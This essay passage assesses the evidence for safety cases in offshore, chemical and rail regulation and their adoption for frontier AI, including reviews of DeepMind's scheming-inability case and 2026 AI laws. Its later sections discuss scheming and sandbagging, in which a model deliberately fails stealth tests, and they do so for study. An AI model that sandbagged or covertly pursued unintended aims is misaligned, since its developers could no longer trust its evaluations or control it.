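| Companies may put their effort into calculating safety and not into better design | How the industry sets goals and shows that it has met them |
| Writing out an argument may increase confirmation bias and make good review harder | Nothing; if true, it applies to every meaning of "safety case" |
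| Safety cases do not replace competent review, and increase the need for reviewers who argue back | Rae thinks all safety work needs strong review; he takes Leveson to believe that strict rules reduce the effort |
| An explicit argument may help people make and justify choices | Whether a required process leaves choices open; it is irrelevant if the rules fix the design |
| Custom and culture may matter more than the form of regulation | Hard to tell, because safety cases often arrive with other sweeping reforms |

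The list is more useful than a definition because people can agree on it without agreeing on what a safety case is. One of the six items is really a possible benefit, the one White and Chambers described. Someone who works under a detailed standard still has to make decisions, and an argument is a good place to explain them.

Leveson's reply, also headed *Fwd* (2014), addressed only the concern about review. She said that effort worried her less than regulators setting goals before engineers could verify that a design met them, which no amount of review could make up for. She had just studied a new air traffic standard that a long list of experts on both sides of the Atlantic had written and checked. Her team easily found important cases missing from the analysis in its appendix, which also took some probabilities "from thin air", especially for human behaviour.

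This is her most specific evidence, and it comes from her own research. It is a strong objection to goal-setting where the goal is very demanding or depends on how people behave, but a weaker one where the goal is a modest target for equipment. Under the earlier formula, about 3,000 flight hours without an undetected error would support a target of 1 in 1,000 per hour, if the testers had an independent way to notice errors.

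But the example also counts against her alternative. The people who did the poor analysis were writing a standard, and they could have based prescriptive rules on the same analysis. Companies would then have followed rules with the same gaps. Her team could find the gaps because the experts had put their reasoning in an appendix, which is a good reason to write the argument down.

Rae's view lay between the two camps. He thought safety cases, done properly, should be better than prescription, because someone always has to judge whether the rules suit the system, and prescription has no place to record that judgement. But he was not convinced that any industry, with the possible exception of railways, did them properly and consistently. If a car is very safe below 40 miles an hour but everyone drives it at 50, he wrote, at some point one has to stop calling it a safe car. Leveson said this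 made a lot of sense, but that she had heard about many serious rail accidents in the past year.

He also proposed that opponents design experiments together to find out, for example, whether an explicit argument helps a reviewer find weaknesses, or whether telling reviewers that a system is probably safe changes what they notice. Such experiments would test the argument without comparing whole countries.

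The table sets each of the main objections against the best reply to it.

| Objection | Target | Best reply | Same target? | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias | The argument | Engineers can search for reasons to doubt each claim and record how they dealt with them | Yes | There is little evidence on how many more errors this catches, and reviewers may be biased too |
| Goals set before methods exist to verify them | The regime, when it relies on goals | The law can combine goals with technical rules | Yes | Nobody can test for the most demanding goals, and the people who write rules may rely on the same poor analyses |
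| Paper safety | The report | A strong regulator challenges the report and inspects the platform | No, this defends the regime | Many reports have no outside regulator, and some inspectors only check paperwork |
| Regulators' capacity | The regime in the United States | Britain, Norway and Australia have capable regulators | Partly, because these are other countries | The United States would need far more money and expert staff |
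| Accident rates | The regime | The claim has no source, and a comparison between industries cannot isolate the effect of regulation | Yes | Refuting the claim does not show that the regime reduces accidents |
| Companies' wish to escape rules | The politics of adopting the regime | The law can keep existing standards and make companies justify their other choices | Yes | Lawmakers might still drop the standards to win companies' support |

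## What studies of effectiveness have measured

Leveson and Wilkinson agree that there is little rigorous evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents. Wilkinson's reasons are that major accidents are rare and that a safety case is only one of many influences on whether they happen. Researchers have therefore mostly measured other things, such as what the regime cost, what companies changed, and what managers and workers thought of it. Studies of the argument and the report have relied even more on opinion.

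### Why 20 years of accidents would not settle it

Suppose an offshore industry has a major accident once in 10 years on average, and a new regime halves the rate to once in 20. If accidents happen independently, the probability of exactly *k* accidents in a given period is

e^(−λ) × λ^k / *k*!

where λ is the average number for that period. Over 20 years, λ is 2 at the old rate and 1 at the new one.

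| Accidents in 20 years | Probability if nothing improved | Probability if the risk halved |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 14% | 37% |
| One | 27% | 37% |
| Two | 27% | 18% |
| Three or more | 32% | 8% |

An industry that had not improved would still have a 14% chance of having no major accidents in 20 years. A 20-year record therefore could not show, at the usual 5% significance level, that the regime worked, even if it had abolished major accidents altogether. If the regime had halved the risk, a comparison of the 20 years before the reform with the 20 years after would still have a 39% chance of finding at least as many accidents in the later period. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting that improvement, an analyst would need nearly 200 years of records after the reform and would have to know the old rate exactly.

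Over a longer period, more things change besides the use of safety cases, which makes their effect harder to isolate. Britain, for example, introduced railway safety case regulations when it privatised the railways. Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016), in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, cite a study which found that serious train accidents per mile kept falling steadily through those years. They think safety cases probably helped sustain this trend while the government broke up the national railway. That may be right, but the figures would look the same if safety cases had done nothing and privatisation had done no harm.

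Researchers funded by HSE studied one part of the offshore regime, the independent verification of critical equipment, which replaced a requirement for each installation to have a certificate of fitness. They tried to estimate what would have happened if certification had continued, and to compare its costs and benefits with those of verification. They had too little cost data and could not separate the effect of verification from other influences, so they interviewed people in the industry instead.

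### The 70% cut in predicted deaths

The most detailed evaluation of the offshore regime is HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), which combines two studies by HSE staff with three by researchers at Aberdeen University.

HSE's staff chose 13 offshore installations whose safety cases contained enough numbers to use. Together these employed about 8% of the offshore workforce. Each operator had calculated the risk before and after its planned improvements, and across all 13 installations the expected deaths fell by about 70%, from 4 a year to 1.19. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction. On one of them, which dated from 1978, the calculated risk to an individual fell from 3.9 in 1,000 a year to 0.83 in 1,000. For the other ten installations, HSE's figures imply a fall of only about half.

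These numbers are predictions from documents that operators wrote to satisfy HSE that the risks would be low enough. HSE argued that many of the uncertainties would cancel out in a before-and-after comparison. That is true of errors that affect both figures equally, such as a wrong estimate of how often pipes leak, but not of optimism about the improvements. Operators were unlikely to predict that the improvements they submitted would make no difference. HSE also acknowledged that companies were modifying the oldest platforms partly for commercial reasons, so it did not credit the regulations with the whole reduction.

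HSE's records of its own assessments are better evidence about the regime. By the end of March 1995, assessors had sent companies 588 notes about problems that would or might prevent acceptance, and companies had resolved 545 of them. HSE lists some of the results:

| What the assessors questioned | What the company did or promised |
|---|---|
| The mooring system of a floating production platform could fail catastrophically | Replaced six mooring lines |
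| A drilling rig's crew might not reach the rear lifeboats in a fire | Promised more heat protection along the routes |
| A drilling rig's owner had not shown that the risks were tolerable, and would not commit to upgrading it | Withdrew the safety case and stopped offering the rig for work in Britain |
| Equipment for separating gas from drilling mud did not meet British standards, on two rigs | Replaced it on one rig and modified it on the other |

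In each case an assessor challenged a company and something changed. But this evidence has no comparison group, and an inspector with a rulebook could have caught the substandard separators. The lifeboat routes are a better example of what a safety case adds, because the assessor asked the owner to show that people could get through a fire. HSE suggested that knowing someone would probe their work might matter as much to companies as the notes themselves, but it could not measure this.

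The costs were clearer than the benefits. The Aberdeen researchers estimated that the industry would spend £2.3 billion to £2.6 billion in response to Piper Alpha and Cullen's report by the end of 1995. They attributed £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion of this to the safety case regulations, although many companies said it was hard to separate this from the rest. HSE's economists had forecast benefits of £2.6 billion to £4.6 billion by 2006, mostly from fewer smaller accidents. By 1995 companies could quantify very little of this benefit.

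### Chemical sites

Brightmine's *COMAH Regulations leave accident rates undisturbed* reports on the first year of the 1999 COMAH regulations, which apply onshore. HSE admitted that they appeared to have had no significant effect on the number of serious accidents at major hazard sites. One year was far too short to judge their effect, and HSE remained optimistic about the medium term.

HSE later commissioned a fuller assessment, *Impact evaluation of the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) Regulations 1999*, which set out to estimate the regulations' costs and benefits and compare them with the government's forecasts. It did not set out to explain why some sites performed better than others. Sujan and colleagues report that HSE's 2006 review of COMAH found no direct evidence that the regulations had reduced the risk of accidents.

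Critics of safety cases can fairly cite this finding against anyone who says the benefits are proven. It is not evidence that the regulations failed, because accident records would probably have been inconclusive whether or not they worked. It is also weak evidence about the offshore regime because, unlike that regime, COMAH does not make an operator wait for the regulator's acceptance.

HSE's *Safety report regime* describes a more informative study, which covered sites that had newly come under the COMAH rules on safety reports. Researchers sent questionnaires to 303 sites, got replies from half, and held 43 interviews. Ninety percent of the sites had changed some of their arrangements for major hazards because of COMAH, and 55% said that without it the changes would not have happened or would have taken much longer.

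The second figure is more useful because it concerns what sites would have done without the law. It is still the sites' own estimate, and those whose efforts had produced results may have been more willing to reply. The study measured the combined effect of the report and the legal duty to write it. It also found that writing a report helped companies see what needed changing but could delay the changes. The researchers judged the question of value for money "finely balanced".

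### Worn equipment and gas leaks

Inspectors can also check whether the equipment described in a safety case works. HSE did this on nearly 100 offshore installations between 2004 and 2007, in a programme called KP3, and found safety-critical equipment in poor condition on many of them. By law, every installation had needed an accepted safety case since the end of November 1995.

Acceptance of a safety case did not ensure that operators maintained the equipment it described. This finding concerns enforcement after acceptance, but the regulator's own inspectors found the problem, which is part of their job. It would take a similar survey from before 1993 to know whether the equipment had been better or worse under the old system.

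Oil and gas leaks are much more common than major accidents, so they are easier to study. Judging by official figures, Britain had about 70 a year around 2010. If a reform halved that rate, a single year's count would be enough to detect the change, because the count would almost never fall as low as 35 if the rate had stayed the same.

A fair comparison is hard to find, and Wilkinson's series starts too late to provide one. Leaks also become rarer as fields run down and platforms close, and a company that takes safety more seriously may report small leaks it once ignored. Even a real fall in leaks would be only indirect evidence about explosions, because a platform with few leaks can still have a large one near a source of ignition. Leak figures are therefore better for judging whether an established regime is improving or worsening than for judging what its introduction achieved.

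### What managers can and cannot know

The Aberdeen researchers interviewed managers at 16 oil companies and five drilling companies, who mostly thought well of the regulations. When asked what had shaped their safety management systems, nine of the 21 companies cited the regulations as a direct influence, and ten of the other twelve gave most of the credit to Cullen's report. The two influences are hard to separate, because the regulations implemented Cullen's recommendations and companies had started preparing before the regulations became law.

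The researchers also gave questionnaires to offshore workers waiting for helicopters, and 1,102 replied. Of these, 72% said that the requirement for an accepted safety case made them more confident that someone was managing or reducing the risks. Only eight people felt less confident. But more than one in five believed that HSE wrote the safety cases, and nearly one in four thought they were HSE's instructions to companies, so some of that confidence was evidently based on a misunderstanding of the system.

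Managers can reliably report what they spent, what they changed and what wasted their time. The drilling companies, for instance, complained that the regulations responded to a fire on a production platform and had little relevance to drilling. One objected to writing separate safety cases for rigs of the same design. A regulator can check and act on complaints this specific.

Managers cannot tell from experience how likely a major accident is. Someone who runs a platform for ten years has a 99% chance of seeing no major accident if the risk is 1 in 1,000 a year, and a 99.9% chance if it is 1 in 10,000. They would almost certainly see none on either platform, although one is ten times as dangerous. If managers say the regime has made a platform safer, they are relying on the same reasoning as the safety case, so their agreement is not independent evidence that the reasoning is right.

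Companies' voluntary use of safety cases is more revealing. Three large oil companies told the Aberdeen researchers they had applied the safety case approach worldwide, including in countries that did not require it. They presumably thought it was worth the money, although a multinational may also find one procedure everywhere convenient.

Later official reviews have also relied heavily on opinion. In 2003 the consultancy Vectra reviewed the literature for HSE on the perceived benefits and disadvantages of British safety case regimes. The UK government reviewed the 2015 offshore regulations through surveys, workshops and interviews. Participants saw the inclusion of environmental hazards as the main benefit, and complained most about having to write a corporate policy on preventing major accidents. Their answers are useful for amending the regulations but can't show what would happen without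 a safety case regime, because Britain already had one before 2015.

HSE wanted the 2005 regulations to shift a significant share of its staff time from assessing documents to inspection and verification, an aim that could be checked without waiting for an accident. The UK government took a "light touch" approach when it reviewed the regulations.

In his earlier paper, Wilkinson offers another kind of indirect evidence, writing that the spread of safety cases into new areas "tells us something about the worth and success" of the idea. But according to Sujan and colleagues, industries adopted safety cases without evidence that they worked, because stating the reasoning seemed obviously better than leaving it implicit. The spread shows that people find the idea persuasive, often after a disaster, when governments are looking for something to adopt.

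### Nine interviews and seven claims

Research on the argument and the report is thinner. In the first three months of 2011, Sujan and colleagues asked experts to review the literature on six industries, including cars, nuclear power and railways. Two other experts checked each review, and people from industry and healthcare discussed the results at a workshop. Sujan and colleagues found case studies and anecdotes, but no empirical evidence that regulation with safety cases works better than regulation without them. This finding carries some weight because Kelly, who did much to develop safety arguments, co-wrote the article.

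A safety case takes up the time of people who could be doing other safety work, so reviewing hazards at a refinery or chemical plant could do some harm. The article still calls this hard to argue, although it also raises the possibility that writing the report distracts a site from its daily operation.

NASA paid for a more direct attempt. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) described twelve uses of assurance cases in different fields, and two years later published *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"*. For the second report, they reviewed the literature and interviewed practitioners. They extracted seven claims about what assurance cases achieve, which concern different things:

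- Two are mainly about the argument: assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, and they help with the problems of certifying modern systems.
- Two are mainly about the report: they organise information better, and they are a practical way to show that a company took proper care.
- Two are about how people work: they allocate responsibility better and make certification more efficient.
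- The last is that they succeed "where suitable".

The last claim is almost impossible to refute, because anyone can attribute a failure to an unsuitable system. The others are testable in principle, but interviews with people who use assurance cases cannot show that another method would have done worse.

Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018), in *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, reported interviews of up to an hour with nine people, including developers, safety analysts, researchers and two assessors from an American certifying agency. The team had invited 45 people, mostly personal contacts and people who attended software safety events.

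Seven of the nine participants said that assurance cases helped developers and assessors to communicate, which is a benefit of the report. Three, including both developers, said that building one made them think more rigorously, which is a benefit of the argument. One analyst explained that writing down an assumption makes you ask whether you have any evidence for it. However, participants found large assurance cases hard to navigate and to keep up to date when software changed. Some also worried that manufacturers could overlook or leave out a danger, so some people who use the method share Leveson's concern about bias.

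Cheng and colleagues then asked participants to rate each benefit from 1 to 5. Communication and rigorous thinking both averaged 3.86, and usefulness for new kinds of system averaged 3.71. These averages are consistent with seven replies. If so, the gap amounts to one person's rating differing by one point. The interviews are a good source of ideas about how assurance cases might help, but nine volunteers can't show how common these experiences are or whether the finished software was safer.

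Stricter tests of particular techniques include Hobbs's experiment on notation and Graydon and Holloway's search for counterexamples to confidence calculations. Neither measured whether having a safety argument makes a system safer.

### How someone could find out

In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2021), Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the evidence for the value of safety cases weak and warn that the field risks "a crisis of legitimacy". All three work at the University of York, where much of the method was developed. They point out that it is also very hard to measure whether other safety activities work. They think the useful question is whether, when and how a safety case is better than the alternatives.

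One proposed study would compare three ways of justifying aircraft software: a safety argument in GSN, a detailed log of hazards, and the documents required by the current aviation software standard. Researchers would first use surveys, interviews and observation to find out whether engineers better understood how the software could contribute to an accident. They would then count the dangerous events the software caused over five years of operation.

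Habli and colleagues expect the benefit of a clearer and more rigorous argument to depend on the system. Such an argument might add very little for ordinary wheel brakes, which engineers understand well, but reduce dangerous events when software taxis an unmanned aircraft autonomously. If so, averaging the results for both systems could hide a real benefit.

They doubt that any company would pay to do the same safety work several times, so they recommend that researchers follow real projects and test each step by which a safety case is supposed to help. For example, researchers could test whether designers change their minds about how safe the system is when the people writing the argument find a contradiction, and whether that depends on how much the designers respect the writers. One result they imagine is that safety cases help only when their writers expect a regulator to review them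 rigorously. That would matter a great deal to the dispute between Leveson and Wilkinson, because it would mean that the argument is of little use without the regime.

Some of the steps could be tested in ordinary experiments of the kind Rae proposed on the mailing list. Suppose researchers plant one serious mistake in a safety argument, and reviewers using their normal method find it 40% of the time. If searching for defeaters raised this to 60%, the researchers would need about 100 reviewers in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference.

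## Safety cases for frontier AI: which of the three exist

Habli and his colleagues imagined one possible result in which safety cases help only when their writers expect a regulator to review them rigorously. That would be a problem for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Developers have begun to write safety arguments and publish reports, but no American or European law requires a regulator to accept either before a model is released.

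### What the founding papers borrowed

Two papers brought the idea into AI in 2024. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) cited the use of safety cases in six British industries. It used GSN for its diagrams and based its method on failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part of a system could fail and the consequences. A developer would describe everything it wants to deploy, including the models, other software and staff, name the outcomes it has to prevent, and justify its assumptions about the setting. Then it would divide the system into parts and assess the danger from each part alone and from the parts together. The conclusion would hold only for a stated period, after which somebody would have to assess the system again.

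In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) took their definition of a safety case from the British defence standard and paid more attention to who would read it. One team would write the safety case, another would review it, and a board or regulator would use it to decide. For the most dangerous systems, they preferred safety cases to detailed rules because the technology changes quickly, developers know more about it than regulators do, and few companies need supervising. They suggested that a government could start by requiring developers to submit safety cases without having the power to restrict deployment. They conceded that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and that using them might be inadvisable until developers had better methods and regulators had capable reviewers.

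Buhl and colleagues overstated how strict the older regimes are. They wrote that a regulator must approve a safety case before a company may build or operate in nuclear power, offshore and onshore petrochemicals, and railways. That is right for offshore platforms and roughly right for reactors. But the operator of an onshore chemical plant only has to wait for the regulator's conclusions, and in 2006 Britain replaced the railway regulations they cite, which date from 2000.

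Neither paper settled how safe a model has to be. As example limits, Clymer and colleagues used a 0.1% chance of catastrophe during the deployment period, and Buhl and colleagues used a 1 in 10 million chance each year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. If the deployment period is a year, the first limit allows 10,000 times as much risk as the second. Both figures were only illustrations, but they are so far apart that a developer could infer little from this literature about what a regulator would accept. By the formula for the shutdown valve, demonstrating the stricter limit from experience alone would take about 30 million years without such an event, so a developer needs other evidence.

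### Arguments about what a model can do

Clymer and colleagues described four kinds of argument that a developer can make. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if nobody restricted it. In a control argument, the developer claims that monitoring and other restrictions would prevent it from causing one. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the model could cause a catastrophe but claims that it reliably behaves as intended. In a deference argument, the developer relies on the judgement of other AI systems that people have good reason to trust. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move down this list as models became more capable.

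An inability argument works much like the argument for the valve. A "red team", whose members play attackers, lists the ways a model could cause a catastrophe and designs simpler tasks that the model would have to master first. If the model fails these tasks even after being trained on them, the developer infers that it could not cause the catastrophe. This inference requires that the tasks resemble the danger, as the valve tests had to resemble a fire, and that the red team has not missed an important route. The argument also requires that the model not become more capable during deployment, which is harder to ensure for a model than for a valve because users can connect a model to new software and tools.

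Most published AI safety cases are sketches or templates. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, Redwood Research and elsewhere have written them to address cyberattacks, misuse, and models that deceive their developers. These sketches and templates help show what evidence a complete argument would need, but they do not establish that any particular model is safe.

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for a real model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It claimed that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that to cause such harm, a model would need to be able to hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans could and to understand its own situation. It then used tests to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities, and the conclusion follows if both premises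 are true.

### Six reviewers and DeepMind's case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines this argument. The project came out of the AI Governance Taskforce at Arcadia Impact, with co-authors from City St George's, University of London, and SaferAI. Six people worked on it for about a day a week over three months. They used Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield had developed with Rushby, so the review is not an independent test of that method.

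Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and noted concerns. The team then checked its scope and logic, described the system for themselves, and worked out how it might cause harm. They searched for defeaters, weighed the evidence and wrote three counter-cases. Throughout, they tried to show that the system was unsafe, an approach they credit to a suggestion by Leveson.

Many of the faults the reviewers found were things DeepMind had left undefined. It had not defined severe harm or specified whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory. It said the safety case covered "internal deployment", which could have meant deployment to a research team or to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind had also listed some defeaters of its own without estimating the remaining risk or explaining why it was acceptable. The reviewers could not tell whether anyone had used the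 safety case to decide about deployment.

They also disputed the premise that a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled humans from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would have to be just as skilled. The reviewers cited two accidents that required no stealth: in July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in August 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

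The CrowdStrike example is useful because it shows that one bad change can get through ordinary controls and do enormous damage, though it doesn't show that a saboteur could get a harmful change past reviewers whenever they wanted. Knight Capital is less useful because the firm lost less than half of the $1 billion that the reviewers had set as their own threshold for severe harm.

The reviewers judged that the test results moderately supported the claim that Gemini did not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack such stealth in actual use. They reached similar conclusions about situational awareness. They also tried to weigh the evidence formally, and found this valuable because it made them look at the evidence from different angles, but the outputs were not directly useful.

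One reason for doubt was sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model without stealth fails the tests 95% of the time, and that a stealthy model doing its best fails 5% of the time. On Bloomfield and Rushby's measure, a failure scores

(0.95 − 0.05) / (0.95 + 0.05) = 0.90

as evidence that the model lacks stealth. Now suppose there is an even chance that a stealthy model would imitate one without stealth, and so fail 95% of the time. The score drops to 0.31. If it would certainly do this, the score is zero. Tests of stealth are especially exposed to this problem because they look for the ability to hide things.

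Some of the criticism may be harsh, because the reviewers judged the work as support for a deployment decision and DeepMind may have meant it only as research. The reviewers acknowledged this uncertainty, praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument, and said that the gaps reflected the state of the field.

The review also shows what an outsider can do without a regulator's powers. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project and could comment on a draft, but otherwise had little contact with the reviewers. They spent much of their effort supplying analysis the safety case lacked. Barrett and colleagues write that with closer contact they could have rejected the safety case early and asked for the missing analysis. Britain's offshore regulator can do this in the first fortnight, and the operator must answer before it can start production.

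### Frameworks, system cards and risk reports

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks, standing policies that set out which dangerous capabilities to test for and when a model needs more safeguards. A framework covers all of a company's frontier models, whereas a safety case covers one system. Buhl and colleagues say that a safety case has to show that the developer followed its framework and explain why following it keeps the risk acceptable. Without that explanation, the safety case would have the same weakness as EN 50129's definition, because a developer could follow a framework that leaves out a danger.

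The published reports differ in how much of this explanation they contain:

- OpenAI releases a system card with each major model, which describes the tests it ran and the safeguards it added. Under its framework, staff also prepare reports on capabilities and safeguards for an internal advisory group.
- Google DeepMind releases model cards and tests its models against capability thresholds for misuse, AI research and misalignment. As Barrett and colleagues point out, these categories do not cover a person misusing a model that is also scheming, or harm from ordinary mistakes.
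- Anthropic releases system cards too, and in 2026 it began publishing periodic risk reports that assess the danger from its models more generally. The first was 104 pages long. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed two of the company's reports on the risk of sabotage by its models.

Buhl and colleagues thought that system cards already contained inability arguments, but only implicitly. A reader therefore has to work out how a table of test results bears on the claim that the model is safe to release. Conlin and colleagues made the same complaint about industrial safety cases in 2003. Anthropic's risk reports come closer to meeting this complaint, because in them the company tries to judge the level of risk.

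At each of these companies, employees decide whether the company's own report is good enough. Outside reviewers at METR can criticise a report but cannot stop a release.

### What the law requires in December 2026

The table covers the main laws in Europe and the United States and the proposals closest to a safety case regime.

| Law or proposal | Status | What the developer must do | Power to stop a model |
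|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | In force; the Commission gained enforcement powers in August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks; companies that signed the Code send the regulator a model report | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, and a transparency report when releasing a model | None specific to unsafe models; the state can seek fines |
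| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill, July 2026 | Publish a framework and transparency reports; the largest developers also hire a licensed verifier | The Commerce Department could suspend a model in an emergency |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Senate bill, 2025 | Submit the most powerful models for government testing | Release would have to wait for testing |
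| Anthropic's draft | Circulating in Congress | Let registered evaluators assess the company and its models | The Commerce Department would need a court order |

Europe has come closest to requiring both the argument and the report. Under the voluntary Code of Practice, a model report has to justify the developer's conclusion that the remaining risks are acceptable and describe conditions in which that justification would no longer hold. The developer normally gives the report to the European Commission's AI Office by the time the model goes on sale, but does not have to wait for a reply.

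California's law mainly requires disclosure. The statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must publish how they manage such risks and report serious incidents to the state, but they do not have to persuade the state that a model is safe.

The FRONTIER Act would add outside assessment. According to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), the largest developers would have to retain a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether their frameworks, governance and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. PolicyRisk reports that the threshold for these developers is $5 billion in revenue and that the bill includes rules on verifiers' conflicts of interest.

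Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, who supports the bill, explains that verifiers would assess whether a developer's framework would be adequate if the company followed it. This resembles the old arrangement in British air traffic control, where the regulator approved a large organisation's procedures and let it approve its own safety cases. It could work well if the framework is good and verifiers check that staff follow it. But no verifier would have to accept a safety argument for a particular model before its release.

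The Senate bill comes closer to an acceptance step. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, it would require developers above a threshold of computing power to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release. Developers might have to take the test without having to pass it, and government testers might never see their reasons for thinking the model safe. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported in July on another bill, which would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of that summer's AI bills had reached the House floor.

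Anthropic's draft became public in October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that developers could pay their evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it.

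In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) criticises Anthropic's draft bill because evaluators could certify themselves and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. To block a model, the department would have to make its own case to a federal court, which would not defer to the department or to the evaluators. Hashim considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on security and on models that escape containment. Anthropic said the draft reflected policies it had advocated since June. After the criticism, it promised to revise the part that would override state laws.

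An offshore operator has to show that its platform is safe enough, whereas under this draft the government would have to show that a model is dangerous. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model might help someone build a biological weapon, but the tests are inconclusive. The developer would have to resolve the doubt before release under an offshore-style regime, but could sell the model under the draft because inconclusive tests would hardly prove an imminent risk.

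No law in force has the second of Hopkins's five features, a regulator that accepts or rejects the company's case. European law does best on the other four. It requires developers to manage risks systematically, imposes a broad duty to reduce them, and gives a public regulator, the AI Office, real powers, although the Office still has to show that its staff can challenge the companies' experts. California's law resembles SEMS, the American offshore rule, because the company must have a system for managing hazards but need not convince anyone that the system is good enough. The FRONTIER Act would strengthen oversight by licensing the verifiers, and Anthropic's draft would strengthen it much less.

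Workforce involvement is weak everywhere in frontier AI. California protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, which matters when a company ignores a warning. But British offshore operators have to explain how the workforce took part in preparing the safety case.

### Is deployment too late to start?

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) is the most detailed criticism from the older safety professions. Its three authors work at the University of York, and Ibrahim Habli also co-wrote the 2021 article that called the evidence for safety cases weak. Their main complaint is that AI researchers use safety cases to justify a finished model. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, of which testing is only one step, and that a developer who trains a model, looks for dangerous behaviour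 and finds none has skipped most of that work.

Their alternative starts with hazards. In their example, a model might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons because its training data included relevant information. The developer would first try to remove that information. Since some would remain, the developer would also train the model to refuse harmful requests, add further safeguards, and record who accepted the remaining risk. Their diagram of the argument has separate branches for development, deployment and post-deployment.

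This criticism concerns both the argument and the report. An argument that relies only on tests of the finished model leaves out evidence about how the company built it, and a report that nobody updates after release soon describes a system that has changed. The criticism fits Clymer and colleagues well, who wrote that they focused on deployment decisions. It is less fair to Buhl and colleagues, who recommended starting the safety case during development and updating it after release if, for example, someone found a new way around the safeguards. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this discussion but think the field has done too little with it.

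They also object to a proposal by Clymer and colleagues that evaluators should review safety cases alongside "risk cases", in which somebody argues that the system is dangerous, as a prosecutor would. Their objection is that the defence ministry considered and rejected risk cases, which were in any case meant to replace safety cases. But the ministry considered a different proposal, Haddon-Cave's Risk Case, which was a shorter safety case with a more honest title. Its decision about that title is irrelevant to Clymer and colleagues' proposal, and Barrett and colleagues' counter-cases show that their proposal is workable.

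ALARP transfers less easily than Feakins and colleagues suggest. They observe that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity of the harm appears infinite, and they offer ALARP as a way out. But no cost is grossly disproportionate to an infinite benefit, so a developer could never refuse a safety measure. Finite figures help only a little. At £2 million for each life, the deaths of 8 billion people would be worth £16 quadrillion. A measure that cut the probability by one in a billion would then be worth

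8,000,000,000 × £2,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = £16 million,

and at a multiplier of ten the developer would have to spend up to £160 million on it. Nobody can measure a change of one in a billion in the probability of extinction, so the result would depend entirely on a guess. A regulator would probably have to fall back on good practice, as Hopkins says Britain's offshore regulator did, and frontier AI has few established practices to compare.

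### Greenblatt's risk reports

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, argues in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025) that writing a safety case has bad "epistemic effects", because it puts researchers in the position of arguing that a model is safe. He expects companies to press for a flattering document, particularly since they probably wouldn't stop if they failed to make a good case.

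He wants each company to publish a report that collects the important evidence for and against catastrophic risk. It would cover incidents, broken commitments, interviews with employees, and dangers that the evidence cannot rule out. Outside experts with no financial conflict of interest would review it, ask for more information, and comment publicly on anything the company had removed.

Greenblatt's point about framing is the same as Leveson's about confirmation bias, and it concerns the safety case as an argument. QNX's success in asking engineers for doubts gives it some support. But QNX kept its safety argument when it changed the question, which is evidence that a company can do both. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog doubted that calling the document a risk report would give its writers enough reason to mention extreme dangers. The history of Haddon-Cave's new name suggests that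 this doubt is reasonable, although Greenblatt also proposes different contents and outside review.

Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case already gathers evidence of risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt has described "paper safety", a familiar result of writing safety cases badly. They are right about what a safety case should be. But Greenblatt is predicting what AI companies will write under commercial pressure, and a better standard does not refute that prediction, since BAE Systems also had a standard and still produced a poor safety case.

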